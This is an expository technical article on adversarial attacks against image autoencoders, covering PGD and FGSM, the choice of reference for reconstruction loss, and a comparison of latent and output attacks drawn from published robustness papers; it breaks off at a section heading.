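# Adversarial Perturbations for Autoencoders: Attacking the Reconstruction Loss

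## What an autoencoder attack needs in place of a class label

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a latent code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The encoder does the compressing and the decoder does the rebuilding. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) write the encoder as $\phi$, which turns an input of $d$ numbers into a code of $n$ numbers, and the decoder as $\psi$, which turns the code back into $d$ numbers. The reconstruction of an input $x$ is then $\psi(\phi(x))$. Usually $n$ is smaller than $d$, so the code cannot hold an exact copy of the input. Training needs no labels and adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the reconstruction close to the input, in the simplest case by reducing the squared difference between reconstruction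 and input.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. Most research on these perturbations concerns classifiers, which fail when they output the wrong class. An autoencoder doesn't output a class, so an attacker needs another measure of failure.

### Variational and masked autoencoders

Two kinds of autoencoder recur in the work on attacks. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose latent code is a probability distribution. For each coordinate of the code the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder works from a random draw. The training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, which grows as the distribution moves away from a standard normal one:

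$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A random draw in the middle of a network makes gradients hard to compute, so Kingma and Welling wrote the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise from a fixed distribution and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. With the noise held fixed, $z$ is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs. They did this for training, but it is just as useful to an attacker. The same image still gives a slightly different reconstruction each time, so in an early attack on autoencoders, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (*Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, 2016) sampled every reconstruction 100 times and reported the average.

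*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE). An image is cut into a grid of patches, 196 in the paper's standard setting, and a fixed share of them, called the mask ratio, is hidden at random. At the default ratio of 75%, 147 patches are hidden and 49 stay visible. The encoder receives only the visible patches. Mask tokens then fill the places of the hidden patches before the decoder runs. Each token is a copy of the same learned vector with a marker of its position in the grid. The decoder predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the training loss is the mean squared error on those patches alone.

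The masking ratio is so high because images are redundant. If only a few patches are missing, a network can fill the gaps by extending the nearby texture and learn little about objects. Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder also matters. When He and colleagues included them, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attributed the drop to the encoder having trained on inputs full of mask tokens, which real images do not contain.

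Reconstruction serves only to pre-train the encoder. He and colleagues then discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder, and train both on whole, labelled images, a step called fine-tuning. Their large model reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of labelled photographs, against 82.5% for the same network trained on labels from scratch. The finished classifier has no decoder, so an attacker who wants to raise an MAE's reconstruction error has to do it during pre-training or keep the decoder for the purpose.

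### How much the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Write the perturbation as $\delta$, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could substitute another picture. The limit is a budget $\varepsilon$ under a stated norm, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, and the perturbed pixels must also stay within the valid range of brightness. Two norms cover nearly all the work:

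- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spend it in one place or spread it thinly.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget has no exact $\ell_2$ equivalent. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1, well over the $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0 that some ImageNet tests use. But that $\ell_2$ budget would allow four numbers to change from 0 to 1, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 forbids. A claim of robustness therefore means little without both the norm and the size of the budget.

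Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why such small budgets do harm. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The change in the sum therefore grows with $n$, even though each input still moves by only $\varepsilon$. The argument doesn't depend on classes, so it also applies to an encoder, which computes many weighted sums.

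The attacks below assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for classifiers. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one step is

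$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, because the $\ell_\infty$ constraint limits each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change elsewhere. The step size is $\alpha$, and after each step the projection $\Pi$ returns every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

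For example, a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the pixel's gradient stays positive, the first four steps raise its brightness to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would raise it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed earlier, is the one-step form. It starts at $x$ and spends the whole budget at once:

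$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation. The gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, so a full-sized step may overshoot. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

PGD can also start from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat the search from many such points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from the classification loss of networks trained on small images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), so the finding may not hold for reconstruction error.

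Two further tools build on this search. Adversarial training finds a perturbation that raises the loss on each training example and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed example. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of the average worst case within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

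*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on classifiers that needs no manual tuning. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimal test for any new defence. It measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Nothing in the search requires a label

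In the PGD formula the label $y$ appears only inside $L$. Croce and Hein make the point plain by first writing the method for an arbitrary function $f$ that turns an input into a single real number, and a set of allowed inputs. The search needs the gradient of $f$ and a way to project back into the set. A classifier's loss on the correct label is one choice of $f$. For an autoencoder the attacker can choose, for example,

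$$f(x') = \|\psi(\phi(x')) - x\|_2^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x') = \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed input. Raising the first is a reconstruction attack, since it measures an error in the decoder's output. Raising the second is a latent attack, since it measures the change in the encoder's output. In both cases the gradient runs back through the network to the pixels, just as it runs back to the weights in training, except that now the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.

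Label-free attacks are also routine outside autoencoders. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, survey attacks on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of one image and dissimilar codes to versions of different images. They write FGSM and PGD with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss and leave the update rules otherwise unchanged.

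In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) present a method for training robust encoders with a masked autoencoder. Because the autoencoder has no classification output, they conclude that "it is not possible to directly use existing adversarial attacks, such as PGD", and propose a new algorithm that maximises the mean squared reconstruction error. Their own experiments show, however, that the PGD procedure can still be used on autoencoders. They report generating the perturbations for pre-training with one-step PGD, and in a later test they run PGD for 100 steps on the distance between clean and perturbed features, with no label in the objective.

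The remark makes sense if "PGD" means the search combined with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Xu and colleagues introduce PGD in that form, and Croce and Hein use "the PGD-attack" in the same sense. So the obstacle is the loss, which takes one line of code to replace.

AutoAttack is somewhat harder to adapt to an autoencoder. Its improved version of PGD accepts any function $f$, but one of the two losses Croce and Hein use with it is a ratio of differences between sorted class scores, and another of the package's four attacks targets particular wrong classes. An autoencoder has neither class scores nor classes. The package can run if someone adds a classification layer to the encoder, but it then tests the resulting classifier rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction.

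The class label also gave the attacker a stopping criterion, which no choice of $f$ provides. A perturbation of a classifier's input succeeds when the predicted class changes, and anyone can check that. When a perturbation raises an autoencoder's reconstruction error from 0.04 to 0.07, whether the attack has worked depends on its purpose.

### What the attack is for

An attacker may want to spoil a reconstruction, make hard training examples, or measure an encoder. This aim determines most of the later choices: what to compare the reconstruction with, which layer to disturb, which patches to perturb, and how long to run the search.

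The simplest aim is to spoil the reconstruction, which matters when people use the output itself, as in image compression or denoising. Tabacof and colleagues count an attack as successful if a slightly altered image produces a wrecked reconstruction, but they note that there are no clear-cut criteria for a good reconstruction, and so none for a successful attack on one. An attack on a classifier can search for the smallest distortion that flips the label. Autoencoders have no such threshold, so they ran each attack at 100 different trade-offs between distortion and effect and reported the whole curve. Success is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the damage to the output at a given distortion budget, preferably over a range of budgets.

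When the goal is to make training examples, the damaged reconstruction does not matter. A perturbation succeeds if the encoder trained on it performs better after fine-tuning. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as mining for hard examples among noisy inputs, and they found that it helped far more than training on random noise. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training, 17.9% after adversarial training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training on random noise of the same maximum size, depending on the type of noise.

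Many researchers use adversarial pre-training to get features that transfer well to new tasks, and Qi and Shah call it a common misunderstanding that the method serves only to resist attacks. The most damaging perturbation is also not necessarily the most useful one for training. When Xu and colleagues pre-trained a small masked autoencoder on perturbed images, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 46.28% with one-step perturbations and 45.77% with ten-step perturbations. That gap is too small to show that the weaker attack is better, but it gives no reason to run the other nine steps.

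An attack used to measure robustness should come as close as possible to the greatest damage the perturbation budget allows. Low measured damage can mean either that the encoder is robust or that the attack searched poorly. Croce and Hein showed that weak attacks had made many classifiers look too robust. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, and all but two had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that autoencoders can also look more robust than they are, because gradients shrink as they pass back through some layers and existing attacks often settle on perturbations that do much less damage than the worst case.

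## Choosing what the reconstruction is compared with

An attacker who wants a wrong reconstruction has to decide what it should differ from. Write $Y(x)$ for the whole autoencoder, so that $Y(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$. Once the input becomes $x+\delta$, the attacker can compare the new output with the original image, with the model's reconstruction of the original image, or with the perturbed image that the model received. With squared error as the distance, the three objectives are:

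- $\|Y(x+\delta) - x\|^2$, the clean-input reference
- $\|Y(x+\delta) - Y(x)\|^2$, the clean-reconstruction reference
- $\|Y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\|^2$, the moving reference, so called because $x+\delta$ changes at every step of the search

A perturbation that does best under one of the three comparisons can be useless under another, even though a good autoencoder has $Y(x)$ close to $x$ and $\delta$ is small by design.

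### Which attacks use which reference

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use the clean reconstruction as the reference, both in their baseline attack on the output and in GRILL, their method for keeping gradients from shrinking on the way back to the input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) attacked VAEs trained on celebrity faces and measured damage against the same reference, although their search increased a distance between latent codes. The paper describes untargeted attacks as making the output as different as possible from the original input, but its formulas compare two reconstructions.

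Comparing the reconstruction with the clean input is the natural choice for adversarial pre-training, because the attack then raises the same error that training lowers. In *AEMIM*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained masked autoencoders to rebuild clean images from perturbed ones. They first tried the same reconstruction loss as the attack's objective, then replaced that objective with a distance between encoder features. The paper by Xu and colleagues is inconsistent about what its pre-training attack compares the reconstruction with, giving two different references.

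An anomaly detector uses the moving reference because it has access only to the input it receives. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) describes an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct ordinary database activity and scores each new entry by the $\ell_2$ distance between the entry and its reconstruction. An attacker who wants to evade such a detector lowers the reconstruction error instead of raising it.

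### What each reference rewards in a linear autoencoder

A simple example is the autoencoder $Y(x) = Px$, where $P$ is an orthogonal projection. $P$ keeps the part of $x$ that lies in some subspace and sets the rest to zero, and the latent code holds the coordinates of the part it keeps. A linear autoencoder that minimises squared error over a dataset of centred inputs is a projection of this kind, onto the leading principal components.

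Let $Q = I - P$, so that $Qx$ is the part of the input that the code discards. Substituting into the three differences gives

$$Y(x+\delta) - x = P\delta - Qx$$

$$Y(x+\delta) - Y(x) = P\delta$$

$$Y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) = -Q(x+\delta)$$

The kept and discarded parts are orthogonal, so the squared length of $P\delta - Qx$ is $\|P\delta\|^2 + \|Qx\|^2$. The attacker can't change $\|Qx\|^2$. Under either clean reference, the attacker can therefore raise the loss only by making $P\delta$ longer, and the best perturbation uses the whole budget in directions that the code keeps. With the moving reference, the loss doesn't depend on $P\delta$. The best perturbation lies entirely in the discarded directions, pointing the same way as $Qx$, so the code doesn't change.

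For example, let $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, so the autoencoder keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0. It reconstructs the input $x = (3, 0.5)$ as $(3, 0)$, so the squared error before any attack is 0.25. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4.

| Reference | Loss in the linear case | Largest loss within budget | In the example | Code moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | $\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert Qx\rVert^2$ | $\varepsilon^2 + \lVert Qx\rVert^2$ | 0.41 | 0.4 |
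| Clean reconstruction | $\lVert P\delta\rVert^2$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Moving | $\lVert Q(x+\delta)\rVert^2$ | $(\lVert Qx\rVert + \varepsilon)^2$ | 0.81 | 0 |

Under both clean references, an optimal attack changes the input to $(3.4, 0.5)$, and the reconstruction becomes $(3.4, 0)$. Under the moving reference, the attack changes the input to $(3, 0.9)$. The reconstruction is still $(3, 0)$, but it is now 0.9 away from the input. So the largest of the three losses comes from a perturbation that changes neither the code nor the output.

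Neither perturbation raises the other's objective. The change to $(3, 0.9)$ leaves the clean-input loss at its starting value of 0.25, and the change to $(3.4, 0.5)$ leaves the moving loss at 0.25. Raw loss values from attacks with different references are therefore not comparable, so a higher value does not mean a stronger attack.

### How much of this holds for trained networks

A trained autoencoder isn't a projection, but for small perturbations it is roughly linear around each image: $Y(x+\delta) \approx Y(x) + J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. Writing $r = Y(x) - x$ for the error before the attack, the three losses become approximately

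$$\|r + J\delta\|^2, \qquad \|J\delta\|^2, \qquad \|r + (J - I)\delta\|^2$$

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues note that an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs must have a rank-deficient Jacobian, so some small changes to the input leave the code unchanged to first order. These changes can still increase the loss when the reference moves with the input, because $J\delta = 0$ leaves $\|r - \delta\|^2$, and the attacker can point $\delta$ away from $r$.

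The strict separation doesn't carry over to networks because a network, unlike a projection, can lengthen a perturbation. If a network makes a small perturbation $\delta$ five times as long, the reconstruction moves by $5\|\delta\|$ and the moving reference by $\|\delta\|$, so their difference changes by at least $4\|\delta\|$. A perturbation of the same size in a discarded direction changes the difference by exactly $\|\delta\|$. When the clean error is small, even a moving-reference attack on such a network will therefore favour the amplified directions, which damage the reconstruction. A larger clean error can still make the attack favour the discarded directions.

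The type of budget also affects the result. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the best perturbation usually moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, so it rarely lies entirely within the discarded subspace. Suppose the code keeps only the average of three pixels, with values 5, 2 and 2. It discards their differences from the average, $(2, -1, -1)$. The moving-reference attack adds $\varepsilon$ to the first pixel and subtracts it from the other two, which lowers the average by $\varepsilon/3$. This shift is a side effect of the attack, and it is a third of the largest shift the budget allows.

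One bound holds for any network, linear or not. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|Y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| \le \|Y(x+\delta) - Y(x)\| + \|Y(x) - x\| + \|\delta\|$$

If the moving error rises by more than the length of $\delta$, the excess must come from a change in the reconstruction. Suppose the mean squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.07 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The root mean squared error then rises from 0.200 to about 0.265. The perturbation can account for at most 0.031 of that rise, so the root-mean-square change in the reconstruction is at least 0.033 per pixel. If the mean squared error had risen only to 0.053, the reconstruction might not have changed.

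That allowance grows with the budget, and attacks on autoencoders often use large budgets. In their 2024 work on faces, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose perturbations that people can see, reasoning that autoencoders resist attack better than classifiers do. A moving reference would be a poor choice there, since much of the measured error could be the perturbation itself.

The moving reference can also give the worse network the lower error when the goal is to remove perturbations. At one extreme, a network that copies every input perfectly, including the perturbation, has a moving error of zero. At the other, a network that removes the perturbation and returns exactly $x$ has a moving error of $\|\delta\|^2$.

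### Original image or clean reconstruction

The two clean references give the same best perturbation in the linear case, where their losses differ by a constant. In a trained network the best perturbations can differ, because expanding the clean-input loss produces a cross term, $2r^\top J\delta$, which increases the loss for perturbations that make the existing error worse. The clean-reconstruction loss has no such term, so it depends on the size of the change in the reconstruction but not its direction.

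If the clean-input error, measured as an unsquared distance, rises by some amount, the reconstruction has moved at least that far. But the reconstruction can also move without changing this error. For example, if the original reconstruction is slightly too bright and the attacked one is too dark by the same amount, both have the same clean-input error, even though the output has moved by twice that error. Comparing the attacked reconstruction with the clean reconstruction measures the whole movement.

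Using the clean reconstruction as the reference also has a weakness, because it does not measure how accurate that reconstruction is. An autoencoder that returns the same grey square for every image would have a clean-reconstruction damage of zero under every attack, so it would look perfectly robust despite being useless. A robustness figure based on this reference needs to be reported with the ordinary reconstruction error.

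Keeping the two numbers separate is also informative. In the study of faces, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked 60 images from each of four groups defined by age and gender, and plotted the change in reconstruction against the initial reconstruction loss. For some images with a comparatively high initial loss of 0.05 to 0.06, mostly of young people, the reconstruction changed by no more than 0.125. Some images of older people had an initial loss of only 0.02 to 0.03, but their reconstructions changed by 0.2 or more. A clean-input score would have mixed the two quantities, and poor reconstruction of the young faces could have hidden part of the difference in robustness.

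If the attacker wants to spoil a picture, though, the clean input is the better reference, because the recipient of a compressed photograph cares how much it differs from the original, not what the codec would have produced without the attack.

### The gradient at the unperturbed image

The choice of reference also decides whether the search can start. Differentiating the three squared errors at $\delta = 0$ gives

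$$\text{clean reconstruction: } 2J^\top\left(Y(x) - Y(x)\right) = 0$$

$$\text{clean input: } 2J^\top\left(Y(x) - x\right)$$

$$\text{moving: } 2(J - I)^\top\left(Y(x) - x\right)$$

If the loss is the squared distance from the clean image's reconstruction, its gradient at the unperturbed image is zero in every differentiable network. The loss can't be negative and equals zero there, so the unperturbed image minimizes it. FGSM and PGD step along the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD started there never moves. Using the unsquared distance doesn't help, because it isn't differentiable at zero.

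Kobayashi and colleagues ran into the same zero gradient in a different task, tracing an autoencoder's error back to individual input features. When they expanded the squared error around the point where the output equals the reference, the first-order term vanished, so they had to use the second-order term.

A random start avoids this problem. The final attack of Xiang and colleagues compares clean and perturbed features, so it also has zero gradient at the clean input, and they add random noise before the first step to avoid this. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues start from uniform noise much smaller than the budget. Attacks on classifiers use a random start to search more thoroughly, but here the attack does nothing without one.

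Very little noise is enough if the search uses only the sign of the gradient. Near the start, the clean-reconstruction gradient is about $2J^\top J\delta$. Each step multiplies the current perturbation by $J^\top J$, which strengthens the directions that the network amplifies most and suppresses the rest. With an $\ell_2$ budget and rescaled steps, this closely resembles power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's largest singular direction. Because the method needs repeated steps, a one-step attack with this reference, which multiplies its noise by $J^\top J$ only once, gives a result that depends heavily on the initial noise.

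An attack with a clean-input reference can generally start from the clean image, because the gradient there is usually nonzero and gives even a single step a definite direction. The linear case is an exception. Its gradient at the clean image is $-2PQx$, which is zero because the kept and discarded parts don't overlap. More generally, the gradient is zero when no small change to the code would bring the reconstruction closer to $x$. A projection meets this condition because it always gives the closest reconstruction available. A trained encoder usually doesn't, since one network has to produce codes for every image. In a VAE the penalty also pulls the codes away from their best values, and an MAE has to predict the hidden patches.

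The one-step attacks on contrastive learning that Qi and Shah describe avoid the flat spot in a similar way. They start from an unperturbed view of an image, but the loss compares that view with another altered version of the image, and the codes of the two already differ.

The moving reference gives a nonzero gradient at the start even in the linear example, where the gradient equals $2Qx = (0, 1)$. This could mislead someone testing all three objectives from an unperturbed input, because the other two would appear broken and this one would move the input straight along the discarded direction.

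This result can change if the programmer marks the reference as constant when computing gradients, which most deep-learning code allows and a programmer may well do. Marking the clean references as constant makes no difference, since neither depends on $\delta$. For the moving reference, the gradient becomes $2J^\top(Y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta))$, which is zero everywhere in the linear case. The search would then never leave its starting point, although the loss as written could reach 0.81.

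The random draw in a VAE can hide the flat spot as well. If the attack compares reconstructions from two independent draws, the expected squared difference is

$$\|\mathbb{E}\,Y(x+\delta) - \mathbb{E}\,Y(x)\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,Y(x+\delta) + \mathrm{Var}\,Y(x)$$

with the variances summed over pixels. The attacker can raise this by making the reconstruction noisier, without shifting its average. Using the same random draw on both sides removes the noise from the comparison at $\delta = 0$ and brings back the zero gradient, so the random start is again necessary. Comparing the two average reconstructions, as the 2024 face study does in its formulas, also removes the variance terms. An MAE needs the same care with its mask, because two different masks would give two different reconstructions of an untouched image.

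### Two versions of the MIMIR attack

The paper by Xu and colleagues gives two objectives for the perturbation used in pre-training. The step-by-step listing of the algorithm maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}(x+\delta,\; x_{re}), \qquad x_{re} = Y(x+\delta),$$

which is a moving reference. The equation for the full training objective maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}(Y(x+\delta),\, x)$, which is a clean-input reference. Read literally, the listing allows an even odder attack. It computes $x_{re}$ on the line before the maximisation, and if that value then stays fixed, the search only pushes pixels away from a finished picture and never uses the network's gradient.

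Most of the paper supports the clean-input version. The text introduces the attack as maximising the training error, which compares the reconstruction with the natural image. Xu and colleagues stress that, unlike the original MAE, their method doesn't use the encoder's input as its target. The listing may contain a slip.

The discrepancy between the two formulas might not matter in practice. The attack perturbs only visible patches, so if the error is computed only on hidden patches, as in the original MAE, $x+\delta$ and $x$ are identical wherever the error is measured. If the error covers the whole image, the formulas define different attacks, and anyone reproducing the method should check the released code before choosing one.

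### Squared error, cosine, Wasserstein and perceptual distances

Any of the three references works with a distance other than squared error. Taking the mean of the squared errors instead of the sum, or the square root of the total, changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so a sign-based attack on a single image takes the same steps. The square root does matter when one perturbation has to work on many images. Summing the squared errors across images gives more weight to those that are already badly damaged, while summing each image's square root spreads the weight more evenly.

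Cosine distance measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the linear example, the attack changed the reconstruction from $(3, 0)$ to $(3.4, 0)$. The squared error between them is 0.16, but their cosine distance is zero because they point the same way. Brightening every pixel by the same factor therefore doesn't increase the cosine distance, so an attacker using it on pixels has to change the picture's pattern. The attacker may prefer this if brightness is easy to correct afterwards.

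Wasserstein distance compares two distributions by the least effort needed to turn one into the other. It suits a VAE, whose codes are distributions. Between two codes with means $\mu_j$ and $\mu'_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma'_j$, the squared distance is

$$W_2^2 = \sum_j (\mu_j - \mu'_j)^2 + (\sigma_j - \sigma'_j)^2$$

The KL divergence, another common choice for VAE codes, measures a shift in the mean relative to the spread. If the mean moves by 0.1 and the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the divergence is 0.5, but at a standard deviation of 1 it is only 0.005. The squared Wasserstein distance is 0.01 in both cases. An attack that uses KL will therefore concentrate on coordinates where the encoder's standard deviation is small.

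Using Wasserstein distance on images means deciding what the distribution is. If it is just the collection of pixel values, positions don't count, so shuffling the pixels of a reconstruction doesn't change the distance. KL divergence doesn't apply directly to an ordinary reconstruction, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the layers they attack don't output distributions.

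They tested $\ell_2$, Wasserstein and cosine distances, reasoning that none works best everywhere. Cosine gave the strongest attack on an autoencoder with a diffusion model as its decoder. On a VAE with an extra penalty for dependence between code coordinates, the strongest of the ordinary attacks used $\ell_2$ on the output. They scored every attack by the $\ell_2$ change in the reconstruction, so the cosine attack came out strongest on a measure it didn't optimise. But the diffusion decoder took a lot of compute to run, so on that model they compared only encoder representations. The result therefore supports using cosine to compare codes, but doesn't test it for comparing pictures.

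Perceptual distances pass both images through a separate, already trained vision network and compare its internal features. They address a weakness of squared error, which grows sharply when a fine texture shifts by one pixel, although a viewer would hardly notice. None of the attacks above optimises a perceptual distance. Doing so requires passing the gradient through the vision network, which is itself open to adversarial perturbations. The search may therefore find a reconstruction that looks almost unchanged to a person but is far away in that network's features, which means it has fooled the vision network rather than the autoencoder. A sensible precaution is to score the finished attack with a distance that the search didn't use, such as plain squared error or the features of a different network.

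## Choosing between the output and the latent code

Researchers first compared reconstruction attacks with latent attacks on variational autoencoders. Most of these attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed to make the decoder produce one particular wrong picture.

### Matching a target image

Tabacof and colleagues first attacked the output. They searched for a small change to an original image that would bring its reconstruction close to a target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They don't explain why, but squared error may be part of the reason, since it favors an average of the two images, and an average of two digits is blurry.

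They then matched the codes instead. Let $z_a$ be the code of the perturbed image and $z_t$ the code of the target. The attack solves

$$\min_\delta\; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\|\delta\| \qquad \text{subject to } L \le x + \delta \le U$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the darkest and brightest valid pixel values. Instead of a fixed budget, the constant $C$ puts a price on distortion. For ordinary autoencoders the $\ell_2$ distance was good enough as $\Delta$, but for VAEs the KL divergence worked better.

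This may be partly because KL gives more weight to coordinates with a small standard deviation. Training penalizes small standard deviations, so one lowers the total loss only where noise would spoil the reconstruction.

The experiments used 25 random pairs of images, with codes of 20 numbers for MNIST's handwritten digits and 100 for SVHN's photographed house numbers. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier had almost no effect on the reconstructions. With more distortion, the distance between the reconstruction and the target fell almost in proportion, then levelled off once the codes matched. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped for a sudden drop but didn't find one. The SVHN models were much easier to attack than the MNIST models, and VAEs were only slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders.

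### Are autoencoders harder to attack than classifiers?

Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders resist attack much better than classifiers do, but they measured success differently in the two cases. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the target class becomes more probable than the original class, while an attack on an autoencoder has to bring a whole image close to the target.

Their own control experiment shows how much this matters. The target class's probability jumped suddenly when they plotted it against distortion, but the logits, the raw scores that the last layer turns into probabilities, followed a roughly straight line. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the gap between their logits falls steadily from 4 to −4 as distortion grows. The original class's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and nearly half of that drop happens in the middle quarter of the range.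 The label flips halfway through, when the gap reaches zero.

So both networks respond in proportion to the distortion, but only the classifier has a threshold. The comparison shows only that reproducing a chosen picture takes more distortion than flipping a label, not that autoencoders are more robust. A fairer test would count the attack on the autoencoder as successful once the reconstruction looks like a member of the target's class.

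### Three ways to attack a VAE

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) used a test of this sort in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. In their motivating scenario, a sender and a receiver share an autoencoder and transmit only codes to save bandwidth. An attacker gives the sender a harmless-looking picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the picture's code into a request for money.

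They mostly attacked VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an extra network that pushes the reconstructions to look realistic. They tried three losses, each combined with a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the frozen encoder's codes, then looks for an input that this classifier assigns to the target class.
- The VAE-loss attack takes the VAE's training loss and replaces the image to reconstruct with the model's reconstruction of the target. This is an attack on the output.
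- The latent attack lowers the $\ell_2$ distance between the perturbed image's code and the target's code.

To score an attack, they passed the reconstruction back through the encoder and classifier and checked whether it landed in the target class. They also reported the mean $\ell_2$ distortion and the time needed for 1,000 examples:

| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST seconds | SVHN distortion | SVHN seconds |
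|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

With the same number of steps, the output attack took 3.1 times as long as the latent attack on MNIST and 3.7 times as long on SVHN, because it has to run the decoder at every step.

The classifier attack was the least successful. On MNIST it cut the added classifier's accuracy to 0%, but many of the reconstructions still didn't turn into the target digit. This is some evidence that a reconstruction is harder to change than a label, even when success is judged by class in both cases. But the search targeted the classifier, so one would expect the classifier to fail first. On SVHN, no penalty weight tried made this attack effective, so its low distortion there doesn't count in its favour.

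The latent and output attacks did equally well on MNIST when they aimed at the same target image. On SVHN the latent attack was far better. About 85 of its 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, against about 5 for the output attack. The latent attack also used 19% more distortion, which probably explains only part of the gap. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the output attack gave better results with less distortion (8.98 against 9.78), although Kos and colleagues judged these results by eye and used different penalty weights. They summarize the latent attack as consistently best, which doesn't fit the CelebA results.

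Kos and colleagues also questioned the failure of the 2016 output attack, because the attack sounded similar to their VAE-loss attack, which they found very successful. But their own result on SVHN was also close to a failure. Output attacks seem to be able to work, but their success seems to depend heavily on the model and the data.

### Plotting input distortion against output distortion

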